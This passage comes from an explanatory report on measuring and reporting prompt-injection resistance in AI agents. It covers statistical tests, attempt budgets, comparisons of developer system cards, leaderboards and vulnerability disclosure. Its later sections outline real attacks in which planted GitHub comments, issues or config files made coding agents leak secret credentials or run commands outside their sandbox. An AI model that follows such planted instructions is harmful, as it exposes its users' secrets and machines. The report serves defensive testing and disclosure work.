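(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) ÷ n

This gives 0.9 to 11.1 points. For an exact test, the tester looks only at the 28 scenarios on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally vulnerable, each disagreement would be as likely to go against A as against B, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test doubles the probability of getting eight or fewer heads in 28 tosses:

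p = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,8)] ÷ 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036

C(28,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 28 scenarios. The result is significant at the usual 5% level, although the models and their scores have not changed. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision. Adaptive tests can use it too, because the models still face the same scenarios even when the attacker writes different text for each model.

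The laboratory was still a little lucky to get a significant result with 200 scenarios. If the true pattern matched the table, a test of that size would reach significance only about 62% of the time. Reaching 80% power would require about 303 shared scenarios, or 492 runs per model without pairing.

With several runs per scenario, the tester shouldn't pool them all into one McNemar test, which would treat repeated runs as independent. It is better to subtract A's success rate from B's in each scenario and analyse those n differences. The 95% interval is their average ± 1.96 × s_d/√n, where s_d is their standard deviation. To plan such a comparison, Miller gives a formula for the number of scenarios:

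n = (z_α + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/m + σ_B²/m) ÷ δ²

As before, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.842, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. σ_A² and σ_B² are each model's variance across repeated runs of one scenario, and ω² is the variance across scenarios of the gap between the two models' true chances. If the same scenarios are hard for both models, ω² is small and the test needs fewer scenarios.

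### Attempt budgets

An attacker who can send one email can often send 50. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 64% of the time. If instead half the scenarios have a 4% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 50 attempts produce a success in 87% of the vulnerable scenarios and none of the others, or 43.5% overall. The average alone is therefore not enough to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve, because extra attempts don't help in scenarios where the attack never works and add little in those where it works easily.

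The error from assuming equal chances can be large. One coding agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on the first attempt. If all tasks were equally hard, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts, but it solved 52.9%.

An average can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success in every scenario against model A, and against model B a 6% chance in half the scenarios and none in the rest. B looks worse on single attempts, at 3% against 2%, but after 50 attempts per scenario, attacks have succeeded at least once in 48% of B's scenarios and 64% of A's. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real reversal between two jailbreaks, attacks in which users try to make a model answer harmful requests.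 Against GPT-4.1-mini, one was less successful than the other on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

Comparing success rates from different attempt budgets is therefore a serious mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival method. That study gave its own method 392 tries at each request and the rival method one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a success rate of 83%. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% against the same model with a similar number of tries, although the judges differed.

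Testing large attempt budgets is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to extrapolate from smaller ones. They assume that the attack's chance of success per attempt varies across scenarios according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts k is large, the share of scenarios in which no attack has yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α). The exponent α comes from the fitted curve and is smaller when more scenarios have chances close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The method is promising for repeated sampling, but a beta distribution implies that an attack eventually succeeds in every scenario. It would wrongly predict, for example, that attackers will eventually get files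 out of a harness that blocks all outgoing email.

The success rate at a stated budget also needs its own interval, calculated from the number of scenarios rather than the number of attempts. The laboratory in the earlier procedure makes up to 200 attempts at each of 30 scenarios for each model, but each scenario provides only one data point, which is whether any attempt succeeded. If the attacker succeeds in 9 of the 30, the Wilson interval runs from 17% to 48%. Qiu's correction for shared templates is also less reliable for this rate. For success within 16 attempts, the widened intervals contained the true score only 76% of the time in the most concentrated design.

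Attackers who stop attacking a scenario after their first success save money without affecting the success rate at the full budget. But dividing all successes by all attempts then gives the wrong success rate per attempt. In the example where half the scenarios have a 4% chance, the result is about 1.2% instead of 2%, because attackers stop early on the vulnerable scenarios and spend most of their attempts on the safe ones. The tester can avoid this error by estimating the single-attempt rate from only the first attempt at each scenario.

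### Attackers that learn

The formulas for attempt budgets all assume independent attempts, but an adaptive attacker bases each attempt on the results of earlier ones. If the attacker learns from each failure, the fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first, and the formulas would underestimate the danger. An attacker who keeps rewording the same bad idea is less likely to succeed within 50 tries than the formulas predict.

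The tester should therefore treat all attempts at one scenario as a single observation, and measure the success rate at each attempt budget directly instead of calculating it from the rate at another budget. If the attacker carries lessons from one scenario to the next, the scenarios are no longer independent, and a full campaign against one model is closer to a single observation. Restarting the attacker from scratch several times, with the scenarios in a different order each time, is the only way to find out how much the result depends on a lucky early discovery.

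Human competitions have the same problem, since one person's attempts resemble each other. In the contest that CAISI helped to analyse, participants averaged about 625 attempts each. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect would be about 32, and the 250,000 attempts would provide about as much information as 7,800 independent ones. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and participants who made far more attempts than average would reduce the effective number further.

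### Many models, and the temptation to stop early

Ten models make 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally vulnerable and the tester checked every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair needs a p-value below 0.0011. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. The tester compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The paired example's p-value of 0.036 would be far above the Bonferroni threshold if it were one of 45 comparisons.

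Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of runs a test needs. With the Bonferroni threshold for 45 pairs, telling a rate of 10% from one of 15% takes about 1,470 independent runs per model instead of 686. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant after correction. A tester can limit the extra runs by naming a few important comparisons in the test plan and correcting only for those.

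NIST's approach fits a generalized linear mixed model to all the AI models' results together. It estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each question is, and separates variation between questions from variation within them. In data from 22 AI models on three tests, this generally gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. It can also reveal odd questions worth checking. The method requires extra assumptions, for instance about how difficulty is distributed, so a laboratory that uses it should publish the simple averages as well.

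Stopping a test as soon as it shows a significant difference makes false positives more likely. Suppose a tester compares two equally vulnerable models, checks the results five times at even intervals and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of reporting a difference is then about 14%, not 5%. The tester should either fix the number of runs beforehand or plan the checks and use a stricter threshold at each one. For five checks, requiring p below 0.01 each time is a simple way to keep the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%.

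Testers can also choose how to count failed runs. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs, and the failure rate differed between some of the conditions being compared. The paper therefore reports the result three times, with failed runs dropped, counted as resisted attacks, and counted as successful attacks. *PACE* reports the technical failure rate separately and excludes any result with a rate above 5% from its main table. Both approaches are good practice, provided the tester chooses the rule before seeing the scores.

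### What intervals cannot cover

A confidence interval accounts for chance in choosing scenarios and running them. It can't correct for scenarios that don't represent what agents face in use, or for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. If 10,000 independent runs of obsolete attacks produced no successes, the upper bound on those attacks' success rate would be 0.03%, but an attacker with a new method might still succeed on the first day. Some of the success rates that Nasr and colleagues achieved with adaptive attacks were far outside any interval that a tester could have calculated from the results of the fixed attacks.

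More data can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected a set of supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used to test compliance with AI companies' policies. They judged that, of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. Running the same ten requests thousands of times would give a precise estimate of something other than safety. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem in ComtradeBench, where one version of the harness left the model only the decision whether to retry or skip after an error. The model never chose to skip in 120 episodes, so, as they point out, no sample size could show what effect that choice had.

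An average can also hide rare, severe failures, even when its interval is narrow. In the repaired version of ComtradeBench, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight by average score but scored zero in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787 out of 1. A buyer of an agent that can send money may care more about its worst results than its average.

### A planning procedure

The laboratory from the earlier sections tests four models on 100 scenarios, with five runs of each. Suppose it wants to distinguish an attack success rate of 10% from one of 15%.

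1. **Write down the claim.** It might concern only these scenarios or all scenarios of the same kind, and a single attempt or a larger budget. Here it covers similar scenarios and single attempts, with a smallest important difference of 5 points.
2. **Estimate the correlations.** Old logs from similar tests are the cheapest source. Otherwise, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 separate sources. For repeated runs, the equivalent is at least 15 unrelated scenarios with several runs of each. Suppose the pilot gives a ρ of 0.3, and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' chances across scenarios.
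3. **Calculate the number of scenarios.** With five runs of each, the design effect is 2.2, so 686 independent runs become 1,509 actual ones, or 302 scenarios per model. Pairing reduces that. In Miller's formula, ω² is about 0.033, σ_A² is 0.063 and σ_B² is 0.089, and the answer is 200 scenarios.
4. **Allow for every comparison.** Four models make six pairs. Dividing the 5% threshold by six raises the requirement from 200 scenarios to about 308.
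5. **Compare the answer with the budget.** With only 100 scenarios, the laboratory could reliably detect a gap of about 9 points above a rate of 10%. It must write more scenarios or give up the 5-point claim. Adding runs to the existing scenarios would help only a little.
6. **Plan the adaptive part separately.** Its precision depends on the number of scenarios and fresh starts, not on the number of tries. If 30 scenarios give too wide an interval, the laboratory can test more scenarios with fewer tries at each, as long as the smaller budget still matches the threat model.
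7. **Put the rules in the test plan.** These include the number of scenarios and runs, the groups of related scenarios, the comparisons and their correction, any early checks, the treatment of failed runs, and the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect.

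## Reporting results across models

Even a well-run test can mislead if its report omits details readers need. AI developers publish security results for their own models in system cards, the documents that accompany a release, and buyers compare these results. In mid-2026, the technology news site VentureBeat tried to compare what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published on prompt injection and found that no two companies had measured the same thing.

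### What developers publish

The table combines VentureBeat's findings with the later results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Developer and subject | Where the agent worked | Attacks | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, 129 environments | Adaptive, by professional attackers | Successful tries, with ten per environment | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with |
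| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, by Gray Swan's program Shade | Successful single tries | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to other services | Already known | Robustness score | 0.963 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Internal test | Automated, by OpenAI's program GPT-Red | Attacks resisted, averaged per query | 99.79% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests | Estimated chance of a success within 15 tries | 8.5% with safeguards |
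| Google, Gemini 3 | No test published | None | Nothing | A claim of better resistance, without a figure |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | Public benchmark | Attack success rate | 17.6% without the firewall, 1.75% with it |

Each row describes a developer's practice at one date, not its newest model. The Google and Meta rows predate Gemini 4 and Muse Wonder. OpenAI released a newer card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November.

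Converting the figures to one scale does not make them comparable. GPT-5.5's robustness score of 0.963 is equivalent to a failure rate of 3.7%, against Anthropic's 31.5%, but OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while Anthropic's attackers could change theirs as they went. Robustness scores also make changes look small. The score fell from 0.998 for the previous model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, a drop of less than 4%, but the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

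VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Cowork. Companies that build agents through Anthropic's API get the model without the safeguards in those products. A company that used 0.5% in its risk assessment might underestimate the danger by a factor of 60.

Attack success rates for a single model can vary widely with the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Given up to 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

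Even two tests from the same company can give different results. In Gray Swan's competition, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. Thousands of weak attempts lowered the competition's success rate, and Gray Swan counted an attempt there as successful only if the agent also hid the harm from the user.

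OpenAI's two results for GPT-6 Astra show different amounts of progress. On the internal prompt-injection test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra, roughly a threefold improvement. Part of the gap may arise because the two tests count different things, but OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, the attacker in the internal test. For its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, and it reported 95% intervals. It mentions neither a held-out attacker nor intervals alongside the internal prompt-injection figure. The threefold improvement is therefore safer to quote.

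Comparing one developer's cards over time is also difficult, because the tests keep changing. OpenAI has retired its connectors test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, because recent models do too well on it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. Replacing an easy test is sensible, but a developer should also run the previous model on the new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's attacks.

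To compare current models from several developers, buyers need an outside tester that tests every model the same way. PromptArmor's leaderboard covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, two Gemini 4 models and Muse Wonder. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 model reports, including one for GPT-6.2 Astra, and defines each headline figure beside it, such as "Chance of a break within one attempt". It also dates its measurements and includes a public list of changes. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't check them.

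When disclosure is voluntary, a developer that attacks its own model harder publishes a worse number. VentureBeat therefore counts Anthropic's 31.5% in the company's favor. That is a fair judgment of Anthropic's openness, but the figure doesn't show whether Claude resists attacks better or worse than the models whose developers published less.

### The minimum report

A report that compares several models should include at least:

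- the question, meaning whether the test compares models in one harness or complete agents, and what attacker it assumes
- the full configuration record for every model, with safeguards on or off
- the dates of the first and last run for each model
- the number of scenarios, who wrote them and how many belong to each class of attack
- the rule for a successful attack, with the judge and its error rates
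- results for each class of attack and each attempt budget, as counts as well as percentages
- benign task completion and false positives, separate from the attack results
- intervals for the rates, and for any difference on which the report bases a conclusion
- excluded scenarios and failed runs, with the number for each model and the reason

Omitting one label can mislead readers about what a figure means. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 lists success rates for adaptive coding attacks of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with the note "200 attempts/scenario". VentureBeat describes the 2.09% as the rate for single attempts with safeguards on, but a reader of the summary could easily take it as the chance that an attacker succeeds within 200 attempts.

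Reporting counts alongside rates lets readers catch mistakes. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight models on 147 office scenarios for the security company Alice. Each scenario ran three times, and a model failed the scenario if it failed any run. They later tested newer models, and their text gives Claude Opus 4.8 a failure rate of 0.17, while their table gives it 35 failures and a rate of 0.24. The table is probably right, since 35 out of 147 is 0.24. But the other six rates in the table don't match their counts if there were 147 scenarios, and all seven match if there were 143, so four scenarios may have been dropped from the second round. A sentence about exclusions would have settled the question.

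AMTSO's June draft for tests of protective products has a similar minimum list. It covers the configuration, the sources of the scenarios, the definitions of each outcome, results by category and separate false positives. It also covers the effect on users, such as delays and approval requests, and any departure from the published method, both of which should be reported when comparing agents. The list doesn't include test dates, attempt budgets or failed runs. AMTSO asks for error margins elsewhere in the draft, but only where possible. The minimum for agent tests should include dates and attempt budgets, because hosted models change and attackers can try again.

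### One result written two ways

Suppose a laboratory tests two invented models, A and B, on 200 scenarios. On the first attempt, attacks succeed against A in 4 scenarios and against B in 8. Within ten attempts, they succeed in 30 and 22. A press release might read:

> Agent security ranking 2026: 1. Model A, 98% secure. 2. Model B, 96% secure. Model A is the safest model on the market.

The percentages are correct, but a competitor could use the ten-attempt results to rank B first, with 89% against 85%. An accurate version would start with the conditions. Here both models ran at medium reasoning effort in the same harness, with its default safeguards, from 3 to 14 November 2026. The attacker planted text in emails and revised it after each failure. The brackets show 95% intervals, which assume that the scenarios are unrelated.

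| Invented results | Model A | Model B | A minus B, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, one attempt | 4 of 200, 2.0% (0.8–5.0) | 8 of 200, 4.0% (2.0–7.7) | −2.0 (−4.8 to 0.8) |
| All attacks, ten attempts | 30 of 200, 15.0% (10.7–20.6) | 22 of 200, 11.0% (7.4–16.1) | 4.0 (−0.8 to 8.8) |
| Theft of data, ten attempts | 12 of 120, 10.0% (5.8–16.7) | 16 of 120, 13.3% (8.4–20.6) | −3.3 (−7.9 to 1.2) |
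| Damage to data, ten attempts | 18 of 80, 22.5% (14.7–32.8) | 6 of 80, 7.5% (3.5–15.4) | 15.0 (5.8 to 24.2) |
| Legitimate tasks finished | 88 of 100 (80–93%) | 93 of 100 (86–97%) | −5.0 (−11.4 to 1.4) |
| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | 7 of 100 (3–14%) | 2 of 100 (1–7%) | 5.0 (−0.1 to 10.1) |
| Crashed runs, repeated as planned | 11 | 4 | |
| Scenarios excluded | 0 | 0 | |

The conclusion fits in two sentences:

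> The test found no reliable overall difference between A and B in this configuration and against these attacks, at either one attempt or ten. Attacks that altered or deleted data succeeded within ten attempts in 18 of 80 scenarios against A and 6 of 80 against B.

The results did not justify naming a winner in the press release. Even if A's four failures were all among B's eight, the pattern most favorable to A, the exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. At ten attempts, the laboratory would need nearly 600 scenarios for an 80% chance of confirming a gap like the one it found.

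The evidence for a difference in damage is stronger. In the data behind the table, A alone failed in 14 of the damage scenarios and B alone in 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. The difference remains significant after correcting for the six comparisons in the table, but it counts as a finding only if the test plan separated theft from damage in advance.

### Composite scores and severity weights

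A composite score combines several results into one number, and the formula always includes a judgment about which harms matter most. In the invented test, B has fewer failures overall, but A has fewer thefts. If each theft counts as three cases of damage, A gets 12 × 3 + 18 = 54 penalty points and B gets 16 × 3 + 6 = 54, so they tie. B ranks first at any lower weight for theft, and A at any higher weight.

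More testing can't show which weight is right. A law firm might consider one stolen contract worse than ten deleted ones that it can restore from a backup, while a factory might have the opposite priorities. AMTSO's draft allows testers to count all scenarios equally and leaves severity weights to later versions. In the meantime, AMTSO asks testers to grade each case from low to critical and to disclose their criteria. A laboratory that publishes a weighted score should also state the weight at which the ranking changes. Here, B leads unless a theft counts for at least three times as much as damage.

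Averaging results across different kinds of work hides differences that matter to buyers. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, but that it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests. Someone choosing a coding agent needs the coding result rather than the average.

Similar scores can also come from very different behavior. The security company Reco gave Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores. But Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus, which usually explained what was suspicious. A user who gets nothing back may not realize there was an attack. These were responses to attacks, so they don't show that Fable would do worse on ordinary work.

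### Ranks, ties and bands

PromptArmor prints a 95% interval beside every score, which makes it easy to see how little some of the ranks mean:

| Rank | Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 0.2% to 4.6% |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 1.4% to 7.2% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 3.8% to 11.4% |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
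| 6 | Muse Wonder | 15.2% | 10.1% to 20.3% |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 have different ranks even though their scores are the same. Astra ranks directly above them, but its 2.4-point lead has a margin of error of about 5.7 points either way.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so the common practice of treating overlap as a tie is too cautious. The intervals for Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra overlap slightly, but the difference between the scores is 5.2 points with a margin of about 4.4, which is statistically significant before any correction for multiple comparisons. That margin combines the two models' own margins of 2.2 and 3.8 points (the square root of 2.2² + 3.8²), though a paired analysis is a better way to calculate it.

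The intervals might be too narrow. The note under the leaderboard gives only "k=5", which could mean five repeated runs or five tries for the attacker. Every score is a multiple of 1/210, so each model probably had 210 scored results. If these came from 210 separate scenarios, the intervals are about right. If they came from 42 scenarios with five runs each, and runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the margins should be about 50% wider. Astra's margin would grow from 3.8 points to 5.6, and its difference from Carbon would no longer be significant.

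Testers still have good reason to give buyers a single score. Most buyers won't study a table with eight rows. If the tester doesn't provide a summary, a journalist or a vendor's marketing department will, probably using whichever row makes the best story. Fixing the score's formula in the test plan also stops the tester from choosing the winner after seeing the results.

The best compromise is to publish broad bands alongside the weights and the full table. Testers can't build these bands just by grouping models that are too close to separate. In PromptArmor's figures, Carbon is too close to Argon to separate, as are Argon and Astra, and Astra and Fable 5.2, but Carbon is clearly better than Fable 5.2. Any grouping would therefore either split a pair that is too close to separate or put Carbon in the same band as Fable 5.2.

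Fixed thresholds avoid the problem. For example, a model could enter the top band if the upper end of its interval is below 5%, and the second if it is below 15%. Carbon, whose interval ends at 4.6%, would then be alone in the top band. Argon, Astra, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 would share the second, and Muse Wonder would be in the third. This rule gives testers a reason to run enough scenarios, because a wide interval can put a good model in a lower band. However, Fable 5.2's interval ends at 14.2%, so one or two more successful attacks could have moved it down a band, and readers therefore still need the numbers. A laboratory must also choose its thresholds before testing. The ones here are only an illustration based on known scores.

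### Reasoning effort and cost

PromptArmor ran all 22 models at medium reasoning effort, but each developer decides how much its model reasons at that setting, so one model may use several times as much computation on a task as another. More reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. In Anthropic's browser test with safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking on and never with it off.

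A tester should report the average cost and time per legitimate task beside the security results. If the budget allows, the tester should also run each model at its default setting and at a second setting chosen to make costs roughly equal across models. A model that resists 2% more attacks at five times the price might be worth it for an agent that handles payments but not for one that sorts newsletters.

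The attacker's costs matter too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably make them help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold. The ranking covers only attacks by the user, so it doesn't measure how easily a stranger could hijack an agent. But the same measure would suit prompt injection well, because it accounts for the attempt budget and a buyer can compare it with the value of what the agent protects. The main drawback is that the estimate depends on the testers' skill and can fall suddenly when somebody publishes a better attack.

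### Which claims a test supports

A test supports claims only about the configuration tested, on the date of the test, against the attacks used. None of the results in this section support calling a model "the safest". That claim would require evidence about harnesses and attacks the tester never tried, and about competing models that weren't tested.

Narrower claims can be well supported. GPT-6 Astra had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol both on Gray Swan's attacks and on PromptArmor's leaderboard, where Astra's rate was 7.6% and Sol's was 33.3%. The two tests used different tasks and came from different companies, so together they support the claim that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol. Both Gemini 4 models had lower rates than Astra on PromptArmor's leaderboard, so it doesn't support calling Astra the most secure model available. PromptArmor tested office tasks,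 so its leaderboard also doesn't show that Gemini 4 Carbon is the safest choice for a coding agent.

A claim also has to name the exact model tested. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model released with different safeguards, according to their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). A result for one may not hold for the other on tasks that the safeguards affect.

Results vary much more within OpenAI's GPT-6 family. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article by 鲍 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that in OpenAI's testing GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna resisted 95.80%. If Astra's 99.79% came from the same test, Luna failed 20 times as often as Astra. Free ChatGPT users get Luna, so an advertisement that "GPT-6 resists 99.8% of attacks" would be wrong for most of its likely readers.

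## Disclosing flaws without handing out working attacks

The text of a successful attack is good evidence that an attack success rate is real, but criminals can use it too. A tester who finds such an attack has a duty to tell whoever can fix the flaw, and a separate duty to let each vendor check its score for mistakes before publication. Testers who compare agents often confuse the two.

A tester should promptly send a flaw notice containing the attack to anyone who can fix the problem, including companies outside the comparison. The score check can wait until the runs are finished. The tester then asks every vendor in the comparison, even one whose agent resisted every attack, whether the agent was set up properly and the results were counted correctly. Holding the attacks back until the scores are sent leaves users exposed for longer than necessary. Merging the two processes also lets a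 vendor fix the flaw and then ask for a better score.

AMTSO's June draft asks testers to have the flaws behind novel attacks fixed before publication or to redact the attacks. It also asks them to keep logs for vendor review and disputes. The draft doesn't address the conflict between these duties, and it doesn't say which score to publish if a vendor fixes its product between testing and publication.

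### Deadlines

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and agrees to keep the details confidential for a fixed period. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual period as 90 days. The deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason not to delay.

Vendors of agents often miss the deadline for fixing a reported flaw. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison describes a series of flaws that Johann Rehberger published in August 2025. In an "alarming number of cases", the vendor hadn't fixed the problem within 90 or 120 days. Publishing an unfixed flaw lets users protect themselves but also helps attackers, as *To Err is AI* (2024), a paper on a public trial of flaw reporting for language models, points out.

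Manifold Security faced that trade-off in September 2026, when it disclosed GitSpawn, a group of eight flaws in seven coding agents. A settings file in a downloaded project could name a command, which the agent then ran on the developer's machine. Four of the flaws were still unpatched at publication, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026) adds that the command ran before any user prompt and outside the agent's sandbox. Users could therefore best protect themselves by not opening projects from strangers, which few would have known to do without the disclosure.

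A comparison can produce thousands of successful runs, and no vendor wants a separate notice for each. A reasonable rule is to notify the vendor immediately of any attack that works repeatedly, isn't already public, and causes serious harm in a configuration customers use. The tester can send the other successful attacks with the logs.

### One attack, several vendors

The security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers planted instructions in titles and comments on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The same attack pattern, which Guan calls Comment and Control, made agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret credentials. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented different attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each attack started with a single malicious GitHub issue.

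The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, and the account of Novee's work in *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026).

| Vendor | Response to Comment and Control (published April 2026) | Response to Novee (published August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
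| Anthropic | Received the report in October 2025, paid $100 in November and blocked one tool | Released several patches and assigned a CVE |
| Google | Paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system prompt | Rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and changed its trust rules for agents running without a user |
| GitHub | Said at first that it couldn't reproduce the attack, paid $500 in March 2026 and called the problem a known limitation | Not covered |
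| OpenAI | Not covered | Separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the vulnerable file as untrusted |

A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which security teams and scanning programs use to find out what needs updating. None of the three vendors issued one for Comment and Control or published an advisory, so customers with older versions might never have learned they were exposed. Anthropic's $100 looks small for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10.

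Several of these fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent had kept the same tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different text. The claim about Anthropic's agent is an informed but untested opinion, because Guan did not attempt a full bypass of the fix. OpenAI protected its own repository, but Underhill reports that customers with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

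A fix can also change a product during a test. Manifold reported a separate flaw to Cursor on 20 July 2026. Cursor corrected the main problem three days later, closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. Researchers running a comparison that week could have tested two versions of Cursor's agent without knowing it.

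When an attack works only some of the time, both the flaw and its fix are harder to confirm. If an attack works in 30% of runs, a vendor who tries it once will fail to reproduce it 70% of the time, and one who tries three times will fail 34% of the time. Flaw notices should therefore state the number of tries and successes. If a patch only cuts the rate from 30% to 10%, ten runs will still show no success 35% of the time. The tester needs 29 independent runs without a success to rule out a 10% rate at the usual 5% significance level.

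It isn't always obvious whom to notify, either. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility among model developers, companies that deploy agents, providers of harnesses and tools, outside services and users. Novee's attacks exploited the harnesses. Where another company had built the harness, notifying only the model's developer could have missed the people able to fix it. The safest course is to notify every company that controls a part of the agent involved in the attack.

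### Reporting channels

Reporting one attack to several companies is tedious. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The systems required between 4 and 20 fields, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, but most forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when an attack could plausibly work on both companies' models.

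Longpre and colleagues' alternative is an open-source form with six required fields, which can send one machine-readable report to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies. This suits tests that compare agents, because the tester often knows that an attack worked on more than one. A shared channel could attract people trying to steal details of unpatched flaws, so the system stores no reports by default. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

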